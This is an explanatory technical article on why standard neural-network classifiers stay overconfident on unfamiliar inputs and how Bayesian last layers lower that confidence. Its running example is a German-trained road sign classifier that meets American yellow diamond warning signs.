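# Bayesian final layers and a self-driving car's uncertainty about unfamiliar road signs

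## The sign classifier, and how signs change from country to country

A Bayesian last layer, or Bayesian final layer, is a change to a neural network meant to lower its confidence on inputs unlike those it was trained on. A neural network uses a long series of calculations to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the name of a road sign. The numbers that set these calculations are called weights, and a training program adjusts them step by step until the network's answers match the labels in a large collection of examples. In an ordinary network, each weight ends up with one fixed value. A Bayesian last layer replaces the fixed values in the final step with a probability distribution over those weights and keeps all the other weights fixed.

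Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, sort the main methods for estimating a network's uncertainty into five families, one of which includes last-layer methods. They want such estimates because people may not question a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer, whereas high reported uncertainty gives a human the chance to step in. Road signs are a good place to study the problem because they differ between countries, and a car can cross a border in a second.

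### From image to probability

To read a sign, a self-driving car first finds it in the camera image (detection) and then decides which sign it is (classification). The signs are small in the image. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 30 by 30 pixel sign in a 1,280 by 960 road image, which is less than a thousandth of the picture. The classifier works on the patch cut out around the sign.

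To a computer, the patch is a list of numbers, three per pixel (for red, green and blue), so a 30 by 30 patch has 2,700. The first and by far the largest part of the network, the feature extractor, turns this list into a shorter one through many layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The feature extractor's outputs are the features, written φ, and there may be a few hundred of them. Nobody chooses the features. The network learns in training to compute whatever numbers help separate the classes in the training data, and some of these come close to representing a recognizable property such as "yellow" or "diamond-shaped".

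The last layer then scores every class. It holds one list of weights per class, multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant on top. The score is the logit of that class:

z_k = w_k · φ + b_k

Here k is the class, w_k its weights and b_k its constant. Suppose there were only two features, φ = (2, 1), and "priority road" had weights (1.5, 1) and a constant of zero. Its logit would be 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4.

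A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so one more step turns the logits into probabilities. This is the softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

K is the number of classes. If "priority road" has a logit of 4, "give way" 2 and "stop" 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. People usually call the largest of these the network's confidence. A standard network has one fixed value for every weight and a softmax at the end.

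The usual German training set is GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists it with 43 classes and 51,839 images. A classifier trained on it has 43 logits and 43 probabilities that add up to one, with no output for "none of these".

### The yellow diamond

In Germany, a plain yellow diamond with a white border means "priority road". It is sign 306 (*Vorfahrtstraße*) in the Bundesanzeiger, the German federal gazette, and its design follows an international treaty, the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals. The consolidated treaty text published by Riigi Teataja, Estonia's state gazette, describes the sign as a square standing on one corner, with a black rim, a yellow or orange square in the centre and a white band between the two. Under Article 10 of the treaty, published by the United Nations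 Economic Commission for Europe as *Convention On Road Signs And Signals* (1968), drivers coming from other roads must give way at intersections with the priority road.

In the United States, the standard warning sign is a yellow diamond with a black border and a black symbol or lettering. *Warning Signs and Object Markers* (2023), a chapter of the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s national sign manual, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), sets this standard and allows some exceptions, such as fluorescent yellow-green for school signs. The Cross Road sign, one of the yellow diamonds, stands ahead of an intersection and warns that traffic may turn or enter.

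So a driver who passes the German diamond can expect crossing traffic to wait, but one who passes the American diamond should be ready for that traffic to pull out.

In Ohio, a classifier trained on German signs may well label a yellow diamond with a black cross "priority road", with a probability close to one. Priority road is the only diamond among the 43 German classes. The German sign has a white band and no cross, but the band would fill only a few pixels in a patch 30 pixels wide. The American sign is also larger, at 30 inches (76 cm) a side on an ordinary single-lane road against about 50 cm for the treaty's priority sign, but classifiers usually rescale every patch to the same size, which removes that clue.

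Mistaking the Cross Road sign for "priority road" might not be very serious. FHWA advises against using the sign where the approach already has a stop sign, a yield sign or a signal, so the car may well have had the right of way anyway. The same mistake would be much worse with the American signs that announce a stop or yield sign further down the road. These are also yellow diamonds, and a car that took one for "priority road" would proceed as if it had the right of way at a junction where it had to stop or yield.

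The treaty allows both uses of the shape. For its danger warnings, each state chooses either a triangle with a red border, as Germany does, or a yellow diamond with a black rim. According to AARoads Wiki's *Warning sign*, the countries with diamond warnings include Canada, Mexico, Australia, Japan and the Republic of Ireland. A German car could therefore encounter diamond warnings without leaving Europe.

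### What can change at a border

Signs with the same meaning can look different in different countries. The German speed limit sign is a white disc with a wide red ring and a black number. FHWA's *Speed Limit and Turn Prohibition Signs* describes the American one as an upright white rectangle with a black border and the words "SPEED LIMIT". The speeds can also differ. Under FHWA's *Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2023), American limits come in multiples of 5 mph, such as 25, 35 and 45, while the German training set has classes for 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120. A classifier trained on the German set could handle the American design perfectly and still have no class for 45.

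Some foreign signs have no German counterpart. An American road authority that wants to forbid right turns at a circular red light has to put up a sign reading "NO TURN ON RED". The sign makes sense only in a country where drivers may otherwise turn right at red, and none of the 43 German classes has a similar meaning. The lettering is also unfamiliar to the classifier. The Vienna system uses shapes, colours and, where possible, symbols in preference to words, so a German training set contains very little text apart from "STOP". Zhao and colleagues merged sign collections from many countries and arrived at 454 categories, more than ten times the German 43.

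The most awkward change is when a sign looks the same but means something different. A red ring around the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in Germany but 50 miles per hour, or about 80 km/h, in Britain. The treaty permits this because the number is in whatever unit the country normally uses for speed, and adding "Km" or "m" is optional. A German car that read the British sign as kilometres per hour would hold up traffic at 50 km/h, and a British car that made the opposite mistake in Germany would drive through a town at 80 km/h. Photographs of the two signs can be identical, so the car cannot tell them apart from the image alone and has to know which country it is in.

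All of these are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The American speed limit and the "NO TURN ON RED" sign are also out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind absent from the training data. The British 50 is not, since the training data contained thousands of images just like it. The yellow diamond only partly fits the definition. The diamond with a deer in FHWA's *Non-Vehicular Warning Signs* (2009), for example, has the same meaning as the German red triangle with a deer, but its look is new to the classifier and resembles a German sign for something else.

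Gan and colleagues point out that the same type of sign differs visibly even between countries that have signed the Vienna Convention. Zhao and colleagues report that models lose significant accuracy when they are used in a different region, including on nominally identical categories of sign. Signs also change over time. In 2025, a United Nations road-safety forum adopted a proposal to replace the whole text of the treaty and abolish some signs, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*.

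The obvious remedy is to collect foreign signs and train on them. This helps, but Gan and colleagues note that it is costly, that some countries restrict the data and that images from poorer regions are hard to get. A developer also cannot be sure that the collection is complete. The remaining question is whether the car's own output can reveal that a sign is unfamiliar when nobody is there to identify it.

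### Unfamiliar signs and blurred signs

A classifier can have good reason to be uncertain in two different situations. In the first, the sign is sharp and well lit but unlike anything in the training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and a few hundred labelled American signs would remove it. In the second, the sign is an ordinary German speed limit, but rain and motion have blurred the number so that it could be 30 or 80. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not help because the image no longer has enough detail to tell the two numbers apart.

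The car should also respond differently to blurred and foreign signs. If a sign is blurred, the car can wait for the next camera frame, when the sign will be closer and probably sharper. Waiting doesn't help with a foreign sign, because its design will be just as unfamiliar up close.

Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is a modelling convention, not a property of the data, and that the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. The red ring with a 50 is an example. If a classifier is trained on German and British images together and must give the speed in km/h, it can do no better than divide its probability between 50 and 80, however many images it gets. For that classifier the uncertainty is aleatoric. If it also receives the car's location as an input, the uncertainty vanishes. A classifier trained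 only on German signs is worse off than either, because nothing in its training data suggests that the sign could mean anything other than 50 km/h.

### Measuring confidence

A classifier's confidence can be trusted if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. If it makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and about 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident.

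Expected calibration error condenses this into one number. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. In a test of 1,000 signs, the classifier might be 95% confident on 800 and get 93% of them right, a gap of 2 points. On the other 200, it might be 70% confident and get 60% right, a gap of 10 points. The expected calibration error would then be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points.

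That figure holds only for the roads the 1,000 signs came from. In America, the same classifier could be 95% confident and right 40% of the time, an error of 55 points that no test on German roads would reveal. A well-calibrated classifier can also be useless. If a tenth of all signs are 50 limits, a program that answers "50 limit, 10% confident" to every image is perfectly calibrated, but it's useless because it gives strange and familiar signs the same confidence.

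For a car abroad, it matters at least as much whether unfamiliar signs get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random unfamiliar sign gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Suppose two familiar German signs get scores of 0.1 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar American signs get 0.3 and 0.8. The American sign has the higher score in three of the four possible American-German pairs (0.3 is above 0.1 but below 0.4, and 0.8 is above both), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Researchers also use AUROC to measure whether misread signs get higher uncertainty scores than correctly read ones.

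AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all four scores by a hundred leaves it at 0.75, although the network would then appear nearly certain about every sign. A high AUROC therefore shows that some threshold would separate unfamiliar signs from familiar ones reasonably well, but not what that threshold is, and a developer who has only German signs to set it with may set it wrongly. With a standard network, the simplest score to try is one minus the largest softmax probability. If that score had an AUROC near 1 on German signs against American ones, the car would already have a warning signal and would not need a Bayesian layer to provide it.

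## Why a standard output layer stays confident on an unfamiliar sign

Softmax confidence does give some warning of unfamiliar images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report that it separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the images and the network. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar images typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

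Confidence often falls too little on unfamiliar inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new photographs from the same set and 80.0% on pictures of house numbers, which it always got wrong because house numbers are not among the ten classes.

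Pearce and colleagues explain that confidence can fall on unfamiliar images because most of them contain little of what separates the training classes. Their features come out small or in odd combinations, so no class scores far above the others. This mechanism works poorly for the American warning sign, because the sign contains the feature that matters most, the yellow diamond.

### Two signs with the same logit

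A classifier with two classes and two features is enough to show the problem. The classes are "priority road" and "any other sign", which stands for the other 42 German classes. The first feature measures how much the patch looks like a yellow diamond (a negative value means it clearly isn't one), and the second measures how much black pictogram is inside the diamond. "Priority road" has weights (2, 0) and a constant of 0. "Any other sign" always has a logit of 0.

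For the German priority sign, with features (2, 0.1), the logit is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0.1 = 4. The softmax gives a probability of e^4 / (e^4 + e^0) = 54.6 / 55.6, or 98.2%. The American sign has the same first feature and a much larger second one.

| Sign | Features | Logit of "priority road" | Probability of "priority road" |
|---|---|---|---|
| German priority road | (2, 0.1) | 4 | 98.2% |
| Other German sign | (−2, 0.1) | −4 | 1.8% |
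| American warning sign | (2, 3) | 4 | 98.2% |
| American warning sign, both features doubled | (4, 6) | 8 | 99.97% |

The pictogram does not affect the confidence because its weight is zero. One minus the confidence is 0.018 for both the German priority sign and the American sign, so using this value as an uncertainty score identifies the foreign sign no better than guessing.

### No option for "none of these"

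Softmax probabilities add up to one, so the known classes always share all of the probability. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, call this the closed nature of the softmax and blame it for a significant part of the problem.

The output of a 43-class softmax represents complete doubt, with every class at 1/43 (2.3%), only when all 43 logits are equal. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, because adding the same number c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by e^c. Logits of −96, −98 and −99 therefore give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 2 and 1. If a logit measures how well the image fits a class, the negative logits describe an image that fits no class, yet the classifier is just as confident about it.

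The lead needed for a given confidence depends on the number of classes. If 42 other classes all have a logit of 0, a logit of 4 gives a probability of only 56.5%, and reaching 98.2% takes a logit of about 7.7. Real classifiers easily reach leads of that size because of how they are trained.

One simple remedy is to have the car ignore any answer below a confidence threshold, say 90%. Bendale and Boult found that thresholds help somewhat, but that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low probability for every class. Another remedy is to add a 44th class, "other", and train it on assorted foreign signs and advertising boards. This works for the kinds of things the developer thought of, but nobody can collect examples of everything else.

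Bendale and Boult's proposal, OpenMax, compares an image's set of logits with the average set for the class it seems to belong to. If the two are far apart, OpenMax moves probability to an "unknown" class. This would not help in the two-class example, because the German priority sign and the American sign have identical logits. With 43 logits, an American sign would go undetected only if all of them matched the German sign's averages.

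### Training rewards ever larger logits

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the average cross-entropy loss over the training images. For one image, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

The German priority sign, classified with 98.2% confidence, has a loss of 0.018. The classifier already labels every German sign correctly, so accuracy cannot improve, but the loss can still fall. Doubling the first weight from 2 to 4 raises the sign's logit from 4 to 8 and reduces its loss to 0.0003. It also raises the American sign's logit to 8 and its confidence to 99.97%, although the training data included no American signs.

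Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this process has no natural end for linear classifiers on separable data, meaning that some choice of weights gets every training example right. No finite weights minimise the loss in that case, and under gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, the weights grow forever while the ratios between them settle down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the late stage of such training as growth in the size of the weights with a slow change in their direction.

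The weights grow slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so they are only about twice as large after a million steps as after a thousand. The proof also assumes that nothing penalises large weights. A last layer on top of a fixed feature extractor is a linear classifier, so the result applies well to it. In ordinary training, the features change along with the last layer, and the evidence for that case comes mainly from experiments.

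Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, tracked the size of the logits while a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. The logits kept growing for both CIFAR-10 photographs and images of house numbers. In one example, the network assigned an unfamiliar image a confidence of 1.0, the same as a familiar one.

They then changed the loss so that the network could no longer reduce it by making the logits larger. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs, the ordinary network also accepted 50% of the house numbers, while the retrained network accepted 8%. This is good evidence that the growth of the logits is a cause of the problem, at least for images as different as photographs and house numbers.

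Stopping the training earlier would limit the growth, but it can reduce accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tracked the training of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. Late in training, the network's loss on test images rose, a sign that its probabilities were getting less accurate. Its share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27% over the same period, so a developer who cares mostly about correct labels will keep training.

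Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, counteracts overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they added more of it, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Newer networks may even be underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this in three recent designs, with extensive pretraining and stronger measures against overfitting, when they tested them on images like their training data. One design, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 9.4 points.

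So a standard network is not necessarily overconfident on familiar signs. Large logits make it more overconfident about the American sign, but smaller logits would not make it less confident about that sign than about the German one. With a first weight of 1 instead of 2, for example, it would give both signs 88.1% confidence.

### What a single weight leaves out

The second weight is zero because of how gradient descent updates the weights. At each step, it adds every training sign's features to the weights, multiplied by a small number that depends on how wrong the prediction was. For the "priority road" weights, that number is 1 − p for a priority sign and −p for any other sign, where p is the predicted probability of "priority road".

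In the example, a German priority sign contributes 0.018 × (2, 0.1) = (0.036, 0.0018), and another German sign contributes −0.018 × (−2, 0.1) = (0.036, −0.0018). With equal numbers of each, the first weight grows and the changes to the second cancel out, so a second weight that starts at zero stays there. In practice, weights start at small random values, and a weight that the data barely change stays close to its starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. The car's confidence on the American sign would be 98.7% if the second weight stayed at 0.1 and 97.6% if it stayed at −0.1, so the reported confidence would depend on the random starting values.

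A classifier could instead be trained in a country where all signs are diamonds, only the yellow ones mean "priority road", and half of the signs of each colour carry a black pictogram that has no bearing on right of way. It would also learn a weight of about zero for the pictogram, but this zero would be based on thousands of examples, so 98.2% would be a sensible confidence for a yellow diamond with a pictogram.

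The German classifier has the same weights, (2, 0), and gives the same answer, but its training data contained no evidence of what a pictogram in a yellow diamond means. A fixed weight records the best value found but not how much evidence supported it. A Bayesian last layer is meant to include that information.

Small weights hide differences in real networks too. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) examined one class of a network trained on the thousand-class ImageNet collection. It compared 40 images from that class with the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logit was 8.96 for the real members and 8.14 for the unknown images, so the two groups are hard to tell apart by logit. Their features looked clearly different, but many of the differences were in features with weights near zero for that class.

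Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that the small weights are necessary, because the network often has to ignore a feature that identifies one class when it scores another. They propose a score that also compares the features, before and after weighting, with the class average. With this score, the averages for the same two groups were 0.65 and 0.37. They picked this class as an illustration, but the score also improved the rejection of unknown images across five network designs.

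This explanation assumes that the feature extractor preserves the difference between the two signs. The example has a feature for the pictogram, which a real network might have developed because many German warning triangles contain black symbols. Without that feature, the American sign would reach the last layer as (2, 0.1), exactly like the German one, and no choice of last layer could help. Pearce and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on standard image sets and found that overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images contributed more than confident answers in regions of feature space that the training data never reached. The last layer therefore causes only part of the problem, and possibly the smaller part.

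### Confidence far from the data

Doubling the American sign's features raised its confidence from 98.2% to 99.97%, although the sign had not become any more typical of "priority road". Hein and colleagues proved a similar result for whole networks when the input itself is scaled up.

Their theorem concerns networks built with the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function that replaces every negative number with zero. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its number on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches from one to the other, the entire calculation from pixels to logits reduces to a single linear formula:

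z = Vx + a

Here x is the list of pixel values, V is a table of numbers with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. A different pattern of switches gives a different V and a. The network is therefore made up of linear pieces, each valid in its own region of the space of possible inputs.

Multiplying every pixel value by an increasing factor α moves the input outwards along a straight line. There are only finitely many regions, and a straight line cannot re-enter a region it has left, so the input eventually reaches a region that it never leaves. In that region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. The logit of the class with the largest v_k · x eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with α, so that class's softmax probability approaches 1.

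The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, the usual kinds of pooling, and the leaky ReLU, a close variant of the ReLU. It requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region, since the gap between the scores of two classes with identical rows would not grow. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every starting image, except those with an exact tie for the largest v_k · x. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit.

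Photographs don't meet that last condition because a pixel has a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. To test how far the effect reaches, they fed random noise to four networks and scaled it up until the confidence hit 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range of pixel values, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

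Scaling up a photograph of the German diamond makes it brighter but doesn't add the American sign's black cross. In the example, the scaled-up German sign would have features (4, 0.2), while the American sign has (2, 3). The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a classifier will be confident about American signs. It does show that a ReLU network doesn't automatically become less confident as inputs get further from its training data.

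Some other classifiers do lose confidence on inputs far from their training data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training examples. When an input is far from all of these examples, every score approaches zero and the class probabilities become nearly equal, at about 2.3% each for 43 classes.

They also tried to reduce the overconfidence by adding noise images to the training data and training the network to give every class equal probability on them, even after small changes chosen to raise its confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, this cut the average confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, it was still 76.4%. An American road sign resembles a German one far more than it resembles noise, so this kind of training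 may well do little to reduce a German-trained network's overconfidence on American signs.

### Temperature scaling

If a network is overconfident, a developer can also lower its confidence afterwards. Guo and colleagues popularised a very simple way of doing this, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + e^(z_2/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

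A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them further apart. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images held back from training. Finding it takes a fraction of a second.

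Temperature scaling works well on familiar images. It reduced the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 points to 1.3. It also corrects underconfidence, and in tests by Hekler and colleagues it reduced ConvNeXt's error from 9.4 points to 1.6. But correcting an underconfident network requires a temperature T below 1, which raises confidence on every image, including American signs.

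Temperature scaling divides the logits for the German priority sign and the American sign by the same number, T. At T = 2, both logits become 2 and both confidences 88.1%. At T = 4, both confidences are 73.1%. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two images gets the higher confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. With 43 classes, the order can change a little because the confidence depends on several differences between logits, but two signs with the same logits still get equal confidence at every temperature.

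Fitting T makes the problem worse, because T depends only on German signs. Suppose the developer fits it on 1,000 of them, the top class leads by 4 on each, and the classifier gets 950 right. Cross-entropy is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy, so T is 1.36 and the confidence is 95%. If the classifier gets 990 right, T is 0.87 and the confidence is 99%. The American sign gets the same 95% or 99% confidence, which is the classifier's accuracy on German signs.

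Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier makes no mistakes on those 1,000 signs, the best temperature is zero. Every prediction then becomes 100% confident. An accurate classifier can easily make no mistakes on a small calibration set. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as one safeguard.

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the images used for fitting and the images encountered later come from the same distribution. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), most of the field long tested new calibration methods only under that condition. Hekler and colleagues found that calibration helps less as images differ more from the training data, and that it can do harm.

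More flexible corrections have the same limit. Matrix scaling, for example, replaces the single T with a table of fitted numbers, but it still computes its answer from the logits, which are identical for the two signs. The signs differ in the second feature, 0.1 against 3, so a useful correction has to depend on the features. Putting a probability distribution over the last layer's weights achieves this, and *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that even a simple approximate distribution prevents overconfidence far from the training data.

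## How uncertain last-layer weights lower that confidence

Many settings of the last layer's weights fit the German training signs almost equally well but give different answers for the American sign. In the two-class example, training ended with a weight of 2 on the yellow-diamond feature and 0 on the pictogram feature. Changing the pictogram weight to 2 or −2 hardly alters the answer for the German priority sign, whose pictogram feature is only 0.1. The American sign's pictogram feature is 3, so the same change decides the answer there.

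| Weights | "Priority road" for the German sign (2, 0.1) | "Priority road" for the American sign (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 98.5% | 99.995% |
| (2, 0) | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| (2, −2) | 97.8% | 11.9% |

A standard network uses only the middle row. A Bayesian last layer uses all three rows, along with every other setting, and averages their answers, counting the more plausible settings more heavily. The average stays close to 98% for the German sign, because the settings agree, but it has to fall for the American sign, where they disagree.

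### Prior, likelihood and posterior

How plausible a setting of the weights is depends partly on the prior, a probability distribution that describes which weights seem reasonable before anyone looks at the training data. The usual choice is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero, with the same variance for every weight. If that variance is 4, the standard deviation is 2, so each weight has about a 95% chance of lying between −4 and 4.

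The likelihood measures how well a setting fits the training data. It is the probability that a classifier with those weights would assign to all the correct labels, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the individual signs. For a single German priority sign, the weights (2, 0) give the correct label a probability of 98.2% and (−2, 0) give it 1.8%, so the sign makes the first setting 55 times more plausible relative to the second. The same sign barely changes the relative plausibility of (2, 2) and (2, −2), which give the correct label probabilities of 98.5% and 97.8%.

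Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × likelihood(w)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all settings turns the products into a proper probability distribution.

For a last layer that predicts a number, such as a distance, this posterior has an exact formula. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) notes that no such formula exists for softmax classification, so practical methods approximate the posterior, usually with another Gaussian. This Gaussian has a mean w̄, which is often the trained weights, and a covariance S, which is a square table with the variance of each weight on its diagonal. The other entries show how the uncertainties of different weights are linked.

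In the example, let the posterior have mean (2, 0) and covariance

S = diag(0.04, 4)

The notation means that the two variances are 0.04 and 4 and all other entries are zero. The yellow-diamond weight is 2, give or take 0.2, and the pictogram weight is 0, give or take 2, which is the same uncertainty it had under the prior.

### Where the training data reduce the uncertainty

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, give a formula for how much the data shrink each variance under one common approximation. If σ₀² is the prior variance, the posterior variance in a given direction is

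σ₀² / (1 + σ₀²h)

A direction is a single weight or a fixed combination of weights. The number h measures how sharply the fit to the training data worsens when the weights move in that direction. If the fit does not change, h is zero and the variance stays at σ₀². If h is large, the variance is close to 1/h and the prior hardly matters.

For the yellow-diamond weight, h = 24.75 gives a variance of 4 / (1 + 99) = 0.04. For the pictogram weight, the example simplifies slightly by setting h to zero, which leaves the variance at 4. The German signs have a pictogram feature of 0.1, which is 20 times smaller than the yellow-diamond feature. Evidence grows with the square of the feature, so the pictogram feature provides 400 times less evidence, and the exact variance would be 3.2.

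With ten times as many German signs and the same mean weights, the pictogram weight's variance would fall to about 1.2, even though none of the added signs has a clear pictogram in a yellow diamond. This weakness arises because a linear layer applies the same weight to faint and bold pictograms, so many faint examples reduce its uncertainty about a bold one.

The off-diagonal entries of S matter when features occur together. Suppose "yellow" and "diamond-shaped" were separate features that always rose and fell together in the German data. The data would then determine the sum of their two weights but not the difference, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would change no prediction. The difference would affect the prediction for a diamond of another colour. The off-diagonal entries allow the posterior to give the sum a small variance and the difference a large one.

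### The mean and variance of a logit

With uncertain weights, the logit becomes uncertain too. If the weights follow a Gaussian, so does the logit, with mean m and variance s²:

m = w̄ · φ

s² = φᵀSφ

The mean is the logit of a standard network with weights w̄. The variance is the new quantity. The notation φᵀSφ means that each entry of S is multiplied by the two features it belongs to, and the results are added up. When S is diagonal, as in the example, this comes to

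s² = S₁φ₁² + S₂φ₂²

A feature adds much to the variance only if it is large in the image and its weight is still uncertain after training. If the last layer has an uncertain constant, its variance is added to the total.

For the German priority sign, s² = 0.04 × 2² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. For the American sign, s² = 0.04 × 2² + 4 × 3² = 0.16 + 36 = 36.16. Both logits have a mean of 4, but the standard deviation is 0.45 for the German sign and 6.0 for the American sign.

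The German sign's logit therefore has a 95% chance of lying between 3.1 and 4.9, which corresponds to a confidence between 96% and 99%. For the American sign, the 95% interval runs from −7.8 to 15.8, so the confidence could be anywhere from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. About a quarter of the plausible weight settings give the American sign a negative logit, which would classify it as "any other sign".

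### From an uncertain logit to a probability

With two classes, one of which always has a logit of 0, the softmax simplifies to the sigmoid function:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bayesian probability is the average of sigmoid(z) over the Gaussian distribution of z. In 1992, MacKay argued for this kind of averaging over the posterior in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* and called its effect "moderation" of the classifier's outputs.

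The average has no exact formula, but a good approximation exists. The sigmoid has nearly the same S-shape as the cumulative curve of a Gaussian, once the horizontal axis of that curve is rescaled so that both have the same slope at zero. Averaging a cumulative Gaussian curve over a Gaussian does have an exact formula. Swapping one curve for the other, averaging and swapping back gives

p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

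For the German sign, the square root is 1.04, the adjusted logit is 4 / 1.04 = 3.85, and the confidence is 97.9%. For the American sign, the square root is 3.90, the adjusted logit is 1.03, and the confidence is 73.6%. The exact averages are 98.0% and 73.8%, so the approximation is off by only about 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points.

The square root acts like the temperature T in temperature scaling, except that each image gets its own. Confidence becomes 97.9% for the German sign and 73.6% for the American one, whereas temperature scaling leaves the two equal. A rule that ignores any answer below 90% confidence would now accept the answer for the German sign and ignore the one for the American sign.

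The car would still label the American sign "priority road" if it ignored the confidence. The square root is always positive, so it cannot change the logit's sign, and a probability above 50% stays above 50%. Kristiadi and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage, since a developer can add the Bayesian layer to a finished two-class network without losing accuracy. In the two-class case, the layer therefore cannot correct a wrong label, only mark it as doubtful.

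The figure of 73.6% measures how far the plausible weight settings agree on "priority road". The real chance that an American warning sign has that meaning is zero, but none of the settings includes the possibility that the sign belongs to no German class.

### How much of the doubt comes from the prior

Almost all of the American sign's variance, 36 out of 36.16, comes from the pictogram weight, because the German data contain no information about that weight. That part is the prior variance multiplied by 3². If a developer had chosen a prior variance of 0.25 instead of 4, s² would have been 2.41 and the confidence 94.6%, which passes the 90% threshold.

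| Variance of the pictogram weight | Confidence on the German sign | Confidence on the American sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.0% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 97.9% | 73.6% |
| 25 | 97.6% | 60.4% |
| 100 | 96.5% | 55.3% |

(The variance of the yellow-diamond weight stays at 0.04 throughout, since the data largely determine it.)

The American sign gets less confidence than the German one in every row, so in this example the prior affects the size of the gap but not the ranking of the two signs or the AUROC. A developer who needs a threshold therefore has to choose the prior carefully, but the German training signs provide almost no evidence about which row is right.

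Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, for two classes, raising the prior variance can only lower the confidence or leave it unchanged, and that the confidence returns to that of the standard network as the prior variance approaches zero. But a very large prior variance also lowers the confidence on familiar images, as the bottom row begins to show.

One way to choose the prior variance is to keep the value implied by training. Weight decay is mathematically the same as a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and stronger decay corresponds to a smaller variance. But developers chose the decay strength to get accurate labels, and it may not suit foreign signs. Another way is to pick the variance that gives the best probabilities on held-out German signs. Kristiadi and colleagues consider this inadequate because it tests the variance only on points near the training data.

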